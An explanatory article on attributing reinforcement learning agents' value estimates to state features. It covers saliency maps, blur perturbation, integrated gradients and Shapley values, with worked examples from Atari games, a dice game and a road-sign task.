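# Explaining a reinforcement learning agent's value estimates through feature attribution

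## What does an agent predict, and what does it mean to attribute a prediction to features?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can from its surroundings. Many agents also learn to predict how much reward is still to come from their current situation. Feature attribution takes one such prediction and assigns a number to each thing the agent observes, to show what the prediction depends on. The main techniques were developed for supervised learning, where a model's prediction doesn't affect the thing it describes, as when a model rates a wine. An agent, however, predicts the results of its own future actions, so it is easy to mistake an explanation of the prediction for an explanation of the actions.

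### States, returns and values

At each time step, the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. The state consists of features, such as coordinates, sensor readings or regions of an image. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Researchers usually model this interaction as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

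*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that passes two junctions on the way to its destination. At each junction the car reads a road sign with two features, an arrow and a distance. The arrow at the far junction points right and the distance is 10 miles, while the arrow at the near junction points left and the distance is 2 miles. The car follows the arrows. Every action brings a reward of −1, and reaching the destination brings a further +10. Turning right at the near junction takes the car off the map and ends the trip.

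The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$ all rewards count equally, and the car's return is 9 from the near junction (−1 + 10) and 8 from the far one, where it needs one more action. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the return from the far junction would fall to −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1.

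Chance often plays a part in what follows a state, so the useful quantity is the expected return. The state value is the expected return from a state under the policy, and the action value, or Q-value, is the expected return if the agent takes a particular action now and follows the policy from then on. In symbols, with $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for the expectation under the policy and the upright bar read as "given":

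$$v^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s], \qquad q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s, a]$$

The advantage of an action is its action value minus the state value, $\mathrm{adv}^\pi(s,a) = q^\pi(s,a) - v^\pi(s)$. It measures how much better or worse the action is than what the policy does on average in that state. At the near junction, a left turn has an action value of 9 and a right turn has an action value of −1. The policy always turns left there, so the state value is 9, the advantage of left is 0 and the advantage of right is −10. At the far junction, both roads lead to the destination and are equally long, so both turns have an action value of 8 and an advantage of 0.

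### How value estimates arise and what agents do with them

Nobody supplies the agent with these values. It has to estimate them from experience, and one obvious way is to wait until an episode (one complete trip) is over and average the returns. Temporal-difference learning, the more common way, revises an estimate after every step. Writing $\hat v$ for the estimate, $s'$ for the next state and $\alpha$ for the step size, the update is

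$$\hat v(s) \leftarrow \hat v(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') - \hat v(s)\,]$$

The agent moves its old estimate a fraction of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The difference between the target and the old estimate is the temporal-difference error.

Suppose the car's estimates both start at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$. On the first trip, the car leaves the far junction, receives a reward of −1 and reaches the near junction, where the estimate is still 0. The target is therefore −1, and the far junction's estimate moves from 0 to −0.5, further from its true value of 8. The car then turns left and receives 9, which raises the near junction's estimate to 4.5. On the second trip, the far junction's target is −1 + 4.5 = 3.5, so the error is 4 and the estimate rises from −0.5 to 1.5. With enough trips,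 the far and near estimates approach 8 and 9. Until then, errors in the near junction's estimate affect the far junction's estimate, because the far junction's target includes the near junction's estimate.

A table with one entry per state is practical for two junctions, but a video game has too many states. Large agents instead compute their estimates with a neural network, and updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for many others. The network normally has far fewer adjustable weights than there are states, so it cannot get every state right, and improving the estimates for some states may make others less accurate.

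*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) names two standard algorithms for training such networks, Deep Q-Networks (DQN) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). The two algorithms use value estimates quite differently.

A DQN agent is value-based. Its network outputs an estimated action value for every available action, and the agent takes the action with the largest one, apart from some random exploration during training. It learns by Q-learning, a temporal-difference method whose target uses the largest action value in the next state:

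$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

(DQN adjusts network weights towards this target; it has no table entry to overwrite.) The estimates therefore decide the action directly, through a comparison.

PPO trains an actor-critic agent, in which the actor outputs action probabilities and the critic outputs a state-value estimate. During training, the algorithm uses the critic's estimates to measure whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. In the simplest scheme, the temporal-difference error is the estimate of the advantage. If the critic's estimate at the near junction is 4.5, a left turn gives an error of 9 − 4.5 = +4.5, so training makes left turns more probable there. A right turn gives −1 − 4.5 = −5.5 and becomes less probable. After training, an engineer can delete the critic without changing how the agent acts. Because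 the critic shapes the policy during training but never chooses an action, an explanation of its output can reveal only a limited amount about any particular choice.

### The estimate, the true value and the return obtained

In the road-sign example nothing is random, so a correct estimate always matches what then happens. A game with hidden information is more instructive, such as the reduced version of Mastermind that Beechey and colleagues also study. The agent has three guesses to find a two-letter code made of As and Bs, and every wrong guess brings a reward of −1. After each guess, it learns how many letters are correct and in place, and how many are correct but misplaced.

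An optimal agent can open with AA. If the code is AA, the return is 0. If the code is BB, the clue rules out every other code and the return is −1. If the code is AB or BA, the clue leaves both possible, and the return is −1 or −2 depending on which the agent tries next. The four codes are equally likely, so the true expected return from the empty board is (0 − 1 − 1 − 2) / 4 = −1. In an episode where the code is AB and the agent guesses AA, BA and AB, the return is −2. If a half-trained critic outputs −1.4 for the empty board, its estimate is 0.4 too low. The episode's return of −2 is not evidence of this error, because even a perfect estimate of −1 would differ from the return for two of the four codes.

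Attributing a value estimate to features means explaining the agent's own estimate, −1.4, rather than the true value. Beechey and colleagues use different symbols for the two for this reason, and they do not address whether the estimate is accurate. An attribution can be correct even when the estimate is badly wrong. After two trips, for example, the car's estimate at the far junction is 1.5, although the true value is 8. A correct attribution accounts for the 1.5, whereas an account of how the signs lead to 8 would describe a calculation that the agent does not yet perform. Even if every feature pushes the estimate in the direction an expert would expect, the estimate may still be inaccurate.

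The estimate can also come from an observer rather than the agent. Suppose the car steers by the arrow alone and ignores the distance. An observer forecasting the car's return may still find the distance very informative. Applying the same attribution methods to the observer's forecast may then give the distance a large attribution.

### Sensitivity and contribution

An attribution gives each state feature a number that measures either how much the feature affects an output or how much it contributes to that output. These two quantities can differ completely.

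Sensitivity is how much the output moves if the feature changes a little while the others stay fixed. Contribution is a share of a gap, and so it needs a second point of comparison, the baseline. The baseline may be a reference input (a typical state, or a blank image) or a reference prediction (such as the average estimate). Where an attribution divides the whole gap, the contributions $c_i$ satisfy

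$$\hat v(s) - \text{baseline} = \sum_i c_i$$

A linear estimate with two features is enough to show the difference. Let a delivery robot observe its battery charge $x_1$ and its remaining distance $x_2$, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and let its value estimate be

$$\hat v(x_1, x_2) = 4 + 6x_1 - 2x_2$$

The baseline input is a half-full battery and a middling distance, $x_1 = x_2 = 0.5$, for which the estimate is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6. The robot is now at $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 1$, where the estimate is 4 + 3 − 2 = 5. In a linear model each feature contributes its weight times its distance from the baseline:

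| Feature | Baseline | Now | Sensitivity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 0.5 | 0.5 | +6 | 6 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 |
| Remaining distance | 0.5 | 1 | −2 | −2 × (1 − 0.5) = −1 |

The estimate is three times as sensitive to charge as to distance, but charge contributes nothing because it is at its baseline. The whole gap of −1 comes from distance. The sensitivities show an engineer which feature would raise the estimate most per unit of change, but using them to explain why the estimate is lower than usual would wrongly single out charge.

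Contributions also have a weakness, because they depend on the baseline. If the reference is instead an empty battery, with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the baseline estimate is 3, charge contributes +3, and distance still contributes −1. Charge goes from irrelevant to dominant even though the robot and its network have not changed. Sensitivities do not depend on the baseline, but they do depend on units. If charge is measured in percentage points, its weight changes from 6 to 0.06, while its contribution stays the same.

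Unlike this example, neural networks are not linear, which complicates attribution in two ways. Sensitivity varies from state to state, so a feature with no effect under a small change may have a large effect under a bigger one. And when features interact, the effect of restoring one to its baseline depends on the values of the others, so there is no longer a single obvious way to divide the gap among them.

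### Which states set the baseline?

For a value estimate, a natural reference is what one would predict without having observed any feature at all. That calls for an average over states, and the average needs weights. The usual choice is the steady-state distribution $p^\pi(s)$, which says how often the agent is in each state while it follows its policy. For a task that runs without end it is the long-run fraction of time steps spent in the state. For a task with episodes one can count visits:

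$$p^\pi(s) = \frac{\text{expected visits to } s \text{ per episode}}{\text{expected visits to all non-terminal states per episode}}$$

The baseline is then $\sum_s p^\pi(s)\,\hat v(s)$. The car visits each junction once per trip, so each has probability 0.5. With accurate estimates of 8 and 9, the baseline is 8.5.

This makes the explanation depend on how often the agent visits each state, as well as on its network. If half of all trips begin at the near junction, the policy and both values stay the same, but two thirds of the visits are now to the near junction, and the baseline rises to about 8.67. The estimate at the far junction is still 8, so its gap from the baseline widens from −0.5 to about −0.67, and the contributions must add up to this larger gap.

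A prediction explanation identifies which observed features make an estimate higher or lower than the baseline. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives the example of an agent that moves on a small grid with coordinates $x$ and $y$ and is equally often in each of four squares. The action value of moving north is 8 in the two lower squares and 9 in the two upper squares, so the baseline is the average, 8.5. In a lower square, learning $x$ alone leaves the prediction at 8.5, because each column holds one 8 and one 9. Learning $y$ lowers the prediction to 8, whether or not $x$ is already known. So $y$ contributes −0.5 and $x$ contributes 0.

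Attribution is harder in the road-sign example because, at the far junction, the arrow and the distance each reveal on their own which junction the car has reached. Whichever feature an observer learns first accounts for the whole change from 8.5 to 8, and the other adds nothing. Shapley values average a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could become known, so they split the change evenly, and Beechey and colleagues report −0.25 for each feature.

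## How do gradients and perturbations show what a value estimate responds to?

The best-known early attributions of value estimates measured sensitivity rather than contribution. Researchers used them on agents that play video games from raw images, where the state features are thousands of pixels. A list of that many scores would be unreadable, so they displayed each pixel's score at its position on the screen, forming a picture called a saliency map. Bright spots on the map mark the pixels to which an output is sensitive.

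### The derivative of the value output

A neural network computes its output from the pixels through a long chain of simple operations. Training runs through this chain in reverse to find how much each weight affects the output. If the reverse pass continues as far as the input, it also gives the derivative of the output with respect to every pixel, all in one computation. A gradient map of a value estimate plots the absolute values of these derivatives:

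$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial \hat v(s)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For the delivery robot with the linear estimate $4 + 6x_1 - 2x_2$, the map would show 6 for battery charge and 2 for distance, so it would no longer show that a longer distance lowers the estimate.

Simonyan and colleagues published such maps for image classifiers in 2013. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to a game-playing agent. They had designed the duelling network, a variant of DQN whose early layers process the image and then feed two separate streams. One stream outputs a single number $V$ for the state, and the other outputs an advantage $A$ for each action. The network combines them into action values by adding $V$ to each advantage, after subtracting the average advantage over the $n$ actions:

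$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\Big)$$

With this design, the network can learn once that a state is good, instead of separately for every action. It outscored a comparable single-stream network on 43 of 57 Atari games.

The two streams also let Wang and colleagues draw separate gradient maps for $V$ and for the advantage of the best action, at two moments of the driving game Enduro. The value map was bright along the road, particularly at the horizon, where new cars appear, and also over the score. The advantage map was almost empty when no car was ahead, and bright when there was a car immediately in front. According to Wang and colleagues, steering hardly matters on an open road, so the advantages depend little on the image, but a car on the horizon can still affect later rewards, which $V$ has to predict.

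A map of a single action value would have mixed the two patterns, and the state-value pattern would probably have dominated. In another game, Seaquest, a trained agent's value estimates for the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15.

The first map is not strictly a map of the state value. Averaging the formula above over all actions cancels the bracketed term, so $V$ is the plain average of the action values, whereas the state value of an agent that always takes the best action is the largest of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two streams lose their original meaning under this formula, but they accept this because the formula makes training more stable.

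Sobh and Darwish (2018), in *Robust Dual View Deep Agent*, drew gradient maps for the value and policy outputs of an actor-critic agent in ViZDoom, a three-dimensional shooting game. In a room with one stationary monster, the bright areas were around the monster. In a task where the agent had to collect medical kits to survive, they were towards a corner that had kits and no wall. Both results are reasonable, but neither separates predicting value from choosing actions as clearly as the Enduro example does. In the monster task, for instance, the monster matters to both the value estimate and the choice of action, because shooting it is the whole task.

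### Blurring a patch and recomputing

Gradient maps of game screens are often hard to read. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) attribute this to the gradient describing the change that moves the output fastest, which may be a faint pattern of pixels that no real screen would contain. They therefore used a local blur, which has a visual meaning, and measured its effect directly.

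Their agents were actor-critic networks with memory, trained on six Atari games with the A3C algorithm. Each agent received one 80 × 80 greyscale image per time step. The actor and the critic shared every layer except the last, which had one output for each action and one for the value estimate.

To find the importance of a location, Greydanus and colleagues first blur the whole current image $I$ to get a second image $B$. They then mix the two with a mask $M$, which is largest at the chosen location and fades towards 0 over several pixels:

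$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + B \odot M$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Where the mask is 0, the original pixel is unchanged, and where it is 0.5, the new pixel is the average of the original and blurred pixels. In Pong, blurring the ball hides its exact position from the network. A grey square would also hide the ball, but it would add edges and a new colour that the network might respond to.

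The altered image then goes through the network with all earlier images unchanged. With $\hat v$ and $\hat v'$ for the critic's output before and after the blur, and $z_a$ and $z'_a$ for the actor's raw score for each action, the two map values at that location are

$$S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat v - \hat v')^2, \qquad S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a (z_a - z'_a)^2$$

The network converts the raw scores, or logits, into action probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues repeat the calculation at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs of the network instead of 6,400. They then enlarge the result to the size of the screen and show the critic's map in red and the actor's in blue.

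Blurring a patch of uniform colour doesn't change it, so an empty area is always dark in these maps, even though an agent may rely on the area being empty. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) points out that perturbation-based saliency maps cannot reveal a decision based on something absent from the frame.

### What the actor and critic maps showed

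The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the ball approached, the bright area covered the agent's paddle and very little else, leaving the ball dark. After the winning shot, the bright area centred entirely on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves against an opponent that always behaves the same way, and so had little need to track the ball. But they blurred only the latest image, and the agent's memory still held information from earlier ones. The ball could also have been dark because the latest image added little to what the memory already contained about it.

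In Space Invaders, the actor's map was bright around an alien as the agent began to aim at it, while the critic's map was still bright around the alien that the agent had just destroyed. When the agent fired, the critic's map became bright around the new target. Greydanus and colleagues interpret this shift as anticipation of the coming reward. Both maps were often bright above the agent's ship, where there may be a shield or a clear line of fire.

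In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents dig a tunnel through one side so that the ball gets behind the wall and destroys many bricks in a row. The critic's map was nearly dark until shortly before the tunnelling began. Twenty frames later it was bright over the far left of the wall, and it stayed bright for the next 70 frames. One would expect the map to mark promising places for a tunnel from early in the game.

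Greydanus and colleagues also drew maps for agents saved every ten million frames during training. The Breakout maps were diffuse at first, but with training the critic's map concentrated on the upper left corner, where the tunnel goes, and the actor's map on the ball and paddle. Across the games, the regions that most affected the actor's output were very different from those that most affected the critic's, even though the two outputs shared nearly all of their network.

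The published maps for Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro, where the agents played poorly, cover only the policy. In Ms. Pac-Man, the policy map did not mark the ghosts that the agent should have avoided, so Greydanus and colleagues looked at the rewards and found that the agent lost none when a ghost caught it. A good critic should still lower its estimate when a ghost comes close, because being caught ends the chance of later rewards, but a policy map can't show whether this critic did.

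### What squaring hides

Suppose a critic outputs 5.0 for a frame, and an engineer blurs three patches in turn:

| Blurred patch | New estimate | Change | Value in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | 5.4 | +0.4 | 0.08 |
| Bonus item | 4.6 | −0.4 | 0.08 |
| Wall | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.005 |

The enemy and the bonus item are equally bright on this map, although the estimate rises when the enemy becomes hard to see and falls when the bonus does. An engineer therefore can't tell from the map whether the critic treats the enemy as a threat. Squaring also exaggerates contrast. The enemy's effect is four times the wall's, but it appears sixteen times as bright, so a map with a few strong spots may hide many weaker influences. For the critic, both problems are easy to fix by plotting the signed change instead of its square.

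The actor's map can show a change when the policy hasn't changed, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the action probabilities as they were. For example, if a blur raises each of three logits by 0.2, the map value is ½ × (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.06. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities.

The red and blue maps also have different units, so their brightness isn't comparable. Multiplying every reward in a game by 10 makes an accurate critic's estimates 10 times larger and its map values 100 times larger, but doesn't change the best policy.

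### Later paths in the value map

Mott and colleagues used the blur method to check an agent they had designed to be easier to interpret. Its network has four attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the positions in the image and passes on only a weighted sum, so a position with almost no weight in any head can hardly affect the agent's outputs. Anyone can inspect these weights, but they don't show which heads affect the policy and which affect the value estimate.

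To find out, Mott and colleagues ran the agent for more than 200 frames of Ms. Pac-Man, blurred the last frame at one location after another, and computed half the squared change in each output. For the policy, they used action probabilities instead of logits, which removes the problem described above. They did the same for a feedforward network without attention.

The two agents' policy maps were similar and mostly covered the area directly around Pac-Man, but their value maps differed. The attention agent's value map extended along several paths through the maze that Pac-Man might follow later, and it matched an attention head that scanned further ahead. The ordinary agent's value map mostly covered the score.

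The attention agent's maps fit the pattern in Enduro, where the value estimate was sensitive to distant parts of the road and the advantage to nearby cars. We would expect this pattern if choosing the next move requires local information and predicting the return requires information about later events. But the ordinary agent's maps from the same game don't fit it. The score may help a critic because it indicates how far the game has progressed, even if it doesn't help choose a direction. A value estimate can apparently draw on whatever predicts the return, and two competent agents may use different cues. The published comparison shows these maps for only one example, so it can't establish how often either pattern occurs.

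*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2021 agent built with separate attention masks for the policy and the state value.

### Value maps in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still draw gradient maps much as Wang and colleagues did. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on games with procedurally generated levels, using images from 48 × 48 to 112 × 112 pixels. In the spaceship game Starpilot, the value map was broad, while the policy map became more local at higher resolution. Trumpp and colleagues suggest that the more local policy maps help explain why agents scored better with sharper images, particularly in games with small or distant objects.

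Other researchers use the maps to train agents. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that differentiates an action value with respect to the image, keeps only the pixels with the largest derivatives, and uses the masked image to train the layers that process images. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier method, Saliency-Guided Q-networks from 2022, which adds a term to the training objective that makes the value function depend more on the regions marked in the map. A focused map of such an agent is weaker evidence about what the task requires, because the training objective encourages focus.

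Most of the findings above are plausible interpretations of a few frames, usually without an experiment to test them. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) instead add up the saliency of all the pixels that belong to an object, such as the paddle in Pong, average the totals over a fixed set of frames, and track that average through training. Because the frames stay the same, any change in the totals must come from the network's weights. They also repeat their main results with several saliency methods, since different methods can give different maps of the same network.

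### Integrated gradients

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) developed a gradient method that can divide a value estimate into shares, which gradient and blur maps do not do. Their examples were supervised networks, but the method needs only a differentiable output, so it also applies to a critic.

The method starts from a baseline input $x'$ and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$. It averages the derivative with respect to each feature along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has moved:

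$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat v\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

At any point on the line, a small step changes the output by the sum, over the features, of each derivative times that feature's movement. Adding up all the steps gives the whole change in output, so the contributions satisfy

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = \hat v(x) - \hat v(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

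To see how the result differs from a plain gradient, let the delivery robot now have a nonlinear value estimate:

$$\hat v(x_1, x_2) = 10 \cdot \min(1, 2x_1) \cdot (1 - x_2)$$

The estimate rises with charge $x_1$ until the battery is half full, after which further charge has no effect. It falls as the remaining distance $x_2$ grows. The robot has a full battery and a medium distance left, $(1, 0.5)$, which gives an estimate of 5. The baseline is an empty battery at the greatest distance, $(0, 1)$, which gives an estimate of 0.

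At the robot's current state, the derivative is 0 for charge and −10 for distance, so a gradient map would assign charge zero importance. But the estimate would be 0 if the battery were empty. The gradient does not reflect this because the function is flat around the current charge.

The straight line passes through both the flat region and the region where charge matters. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along it, charge is $\alpha$ and distance is $1 - \alpha/2$. The derivative with respect to charge is $10\alpha$ for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, which averages 1.25 over the whole line. Charge changes by 1, so it contributes 1.25. The derivative with respect to distance averages −7.5, and distance changes by −0.5, so it contributes 3.75.

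| Method | Charge | Distance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient | 0 | 10 | – |
| Drop in the estimate when one feature returns to its baseline | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.25 | 3.75 | 5 |

The middle row is a perturbation test that keeps the sign of the change in the estimate. Either change alone lowers the estimate to 0, so each feature appears responsible for all 5 points, and the two attributions add up to twice the actual gap. Integrated gradients avoid this double counting.

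A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. For the robot, five evenly spaced points give 1.2 and 4.2, which add up to 5.4 instead of 5. With 25 points, the total is about 5.10. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, and they advise checking the total against the actual change in output.

They also recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image for an object classifier. This advice is hard to apply to value estimates. In the reduced Mastermind game, zero is the best possible return, so it is not a neutral prediction. And if a game never shows a black screen, the critic has not been trained on one and could output anything.

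As with the linear estimate, the contributions depend on the baseline, even when the baselines being compared both have an estimate of zero. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, an empty battery at zero distance, the contributions become 8.75 for charge and −3.75 for distance. Distance now lowers the estimate because the robot's distance of 0.5 is greater than the new baseline's distance, but less than the old one's.

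The straight-line path is also a choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several later variants that change the path, the baseline or both, and all of them keep completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only single path that always gives equal contributions to two features with the same values and interchangeable roles.

One can also average over several paths, which may give different results. Suppose an estimate is the smaller of two features, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, and both rise from 0, $x_1$ to 1 and $x_2$ to 3. Along the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller, so it receives the whole increase of 1. If the features change one at a time, the estimate rises only when the second one changes. Shapley values average over both orders, so they give each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat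 subjective.

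## How do Shapley values divide a value estimate among features?

Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players achieves together among its members. Beechey and colleagues illustrate them with a parliament of 100 members, where two large parties have 49 seats each and a small party has 2. A bill needs a simple majority, so no party can pass one alone, but any two can. If the parties declare their support for a bill one after another, the second party completes the majority and gets the full credit for that order. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so its average credit, which is its Shapley value, is 2/6 = 1/3, and the small party has as much voting power as the large ones.

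Let $v(C)$ be what a subset $C$ of the $n$ players achieves without the others. This $v$ is the characteristic function of the game. With $F$ for the set of all players, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The bracket is the player's marginal contribution, the amount it adds by joining the players in $C$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those players come before $i$. They can arrive in $|C|!$ orders, and the players after $i$ can arrive in $(n-|C|-1)!$ orders. For the small party, the fraction is 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining either large party alone and 1/3 for joining both. The small party changes the result only when it joins a single large party, so the sum is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, as before.

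### The prediction game

To explain a value estimate, Beechey and colleagues treat the feature values of one state as the players. For the car at the far junction, the players are "the arrow points right" and "the distance is 10 miles", and together they produce the estimate of 8. The formula also needs an estimate for every smaller set of features, but a critic normally accepts only complete states. Beechey and colleagues fill the gap with an average over all non-terminal states that share the known features:

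$$\hat v_s(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat v(s')$$

Here $s_C$ stands for the values of the known features in state $s$. The weights are the steady-state probabilities of the states that share those values, rescaled to add up to 1. If all features are known, only $s$ matches and the result is $\hat v(s)$. If none are known, the result is the average estimate, which is the baseline.

This average is the best guess available from partial information, provided that "best" means the smallest expected squared error. Suppose an observer knows only $s_C$ and has to guess the critic's estimate with a single number $g$. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

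$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat v(S) - g)^2 \mid s_C\big] = \text{Var}\big(\hat v(S) \mid s_C\big) + \big(\hat v_s(C) - g\big)^2$$

The observer can't affect the first part, and the second is zero when $g$ is the average. In the road-sign example, an observer who knows neither feature should guess 8.5, which is off by 0.5 at both junctions, for an expected squared error of 0.25. A guess of 8 is right at one junction and off by 1 at the other, for an expected squared error of 0.5. Beechey and Şimşek use the same property to approximate the characteristic function with a neural network.

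The best guess would differ under a different measure of error. If a critic outputs 0 on nine visits out of ten and −10 on the tenth, the average is −1, but the guess with the smallest expected absolute error is 0.

Errors in the critic's estimates carry over into the contributions. After the car's first two trips, the critic's estimates are 1.5 and 6.75, which average to a baseline of 4.125. The arrow and the distance therefore contribute about −1.31 each at the far junction, compared with −0.25 each once the estimates are accurate.

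In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues give a version for action values:

$$\hat q_{s,a}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat q(s',a)$$

The action stays fixed while the states vary, so each action has its own baseline. For a right turn, the car's action values are 8 at the far junction and −1 at the near one, so the baseline is their average, 3.5. At the near junction, the arrow and the distance contribute −2.25 each to the value of turning right. They contribute +0.25 each to the value of turning left, whose baseline is 8.5. Each state is weighted only by how often the agent visits it, even if the agent never takes the action there. This car never turns right at the near junction, so its estimate of that action's value there may be poor.

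### The four axioms

Game theorists justify the formula with four axioms, which are conditions that a fair division should meet. Beechey and colleagues restate each axiom for value estimates.

Efficiency means that the contributions add up to the difference between the estimate and the baseline, which here is $\hat v(s) - \hat v_s(\emptyset)$. For integrated gradients, the same condition is called completeness.

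Linearity requires that when an estimate is a weighted sum of other estimates, each feature's contribution to it is the same weighted sum of the feature's contributions to those estimates. Beechey and colleagues state this for the predicted returns of two policies, but it also applies to two networks that predict the return of one policy. If a critic averages the two networks' outputs, and battery charge contributes +2 to one output and +4 to the other, it must contribute +3 to the average.

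Under symmetry, two features receive equal contributions if learning either one changes the prediction by the same amount, whichever other features are known. The arrow and the distance meet this condition at both junctions. Under nullity, a feature receives zero if learning it never changes the prediction. In the four-square grid described earlier, the $x$ coordinate receives zero for this reason.

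Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Dividing the gap equally among all features satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry but violates nullity. In a lower square of the grid, equal division would give −0.25 to each coordinate, although an observer learns nothing from $x$ about the action value of moving north.

### The dice game

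In the road-sign example, either feature alone reveals the whole state. Beechey and colleagues also use a dice game in which each feature supplies only part of the information. The agent starts with a random roll of two six-sided dice. At each step it may re-roll either die, both or neither, and the episode then ends with probability ½. If the dice add up to at least 10 when the episode ends, the agent receives a reward of 1, and otherwise nothing.

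An agent that has 10 or more should keep both dice, since it is then certain of the reward and the value is 1. In the state (3,6) it should re-roll the 3. A 4, 5 or 6 brings it to a state worth 1. After a 1, 2 or 3 it gets nothing if the episode ends, and otherwise its new state has the same value as (3,6). The value $x$ of (3,6) therefore satisfies $x = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 x$, which gives $x = 2/3$.

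The values of the characteristic function for two states are:

| Known features | State (3,6) | State (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither die | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| First die only | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Second die only | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Both dice | 0.67 | 0.36 |

The baseline of 0.66 is higher than the average over the 36 possible opening rolls, about 0.55. The agent improves bad dice and keeps good ones, so it visits good states more often than they occur in opening rolls.

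With two features there are only two orders. In state (3,6), if the first die becomes known first, the prediction falls from 0.66 to 0.45, and then the second die raises it to 0.67. If the second die becomes known first, the prediction rises to 0.90 and the first die lowers it to 0.67. Averaging each die's two effects gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,[(0.45 - 0.66) + (0.67 - 0.90)] = -0.22$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\,[(0.90 - 0.66) + (0.67 - 0.45)] = +0.23$$

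They add up to 0.01, the difference between 0.67 and 0.66. The estimate for this state is almost exactly average only because the effects of a bad die and a good die nearly cancel out.

In state (1,1), whichever die becomes known first lowers the prediction by 0.21, and the other lowers it by 0.09. Each die contributes ½ × (−0.21 − 0.09) = −0.15. The second 1 lowers the prediction less than the first because an agent with one bad die already has a fairly low expected return.

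### Is a negative feature one that the agent should change?

Beechey and colleagues computed the attributions for every state of the dice game and found that a die had a negative attribution exactly when the optimal policy re-rolled it. They suggest that attributions of predictions might help an agent act by identifying features it should change to raise its expected return.

They describe the policy as keeping every 5 and 6 and re-rolling everything lower, which can't be quite right. A 4 beside a 6 already makes 10, so the agent should keep both. Their published value of 0.67 for (3,6) also depends on the agent keeping the 4, because re-rolling it would reduce the value to 0.625. The attributions still match the corrected policy, since the 4 in (4,6) has a small positive attribution of about 0.01.

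The game is unusually favourable to such a match because the agent can change each feature separately and without penalty, and a higher number is never worse. Minesweeper, which Beechey and colleagues also study, has neither property. Its features are the squares of the grid, and in the two states the paper shows, opened squares have positive attributions and unopened squares have negative ones. A negative attribution is not a reason to open a square, because the square may hide a mine, and opening a mine ends the game with a penalty.

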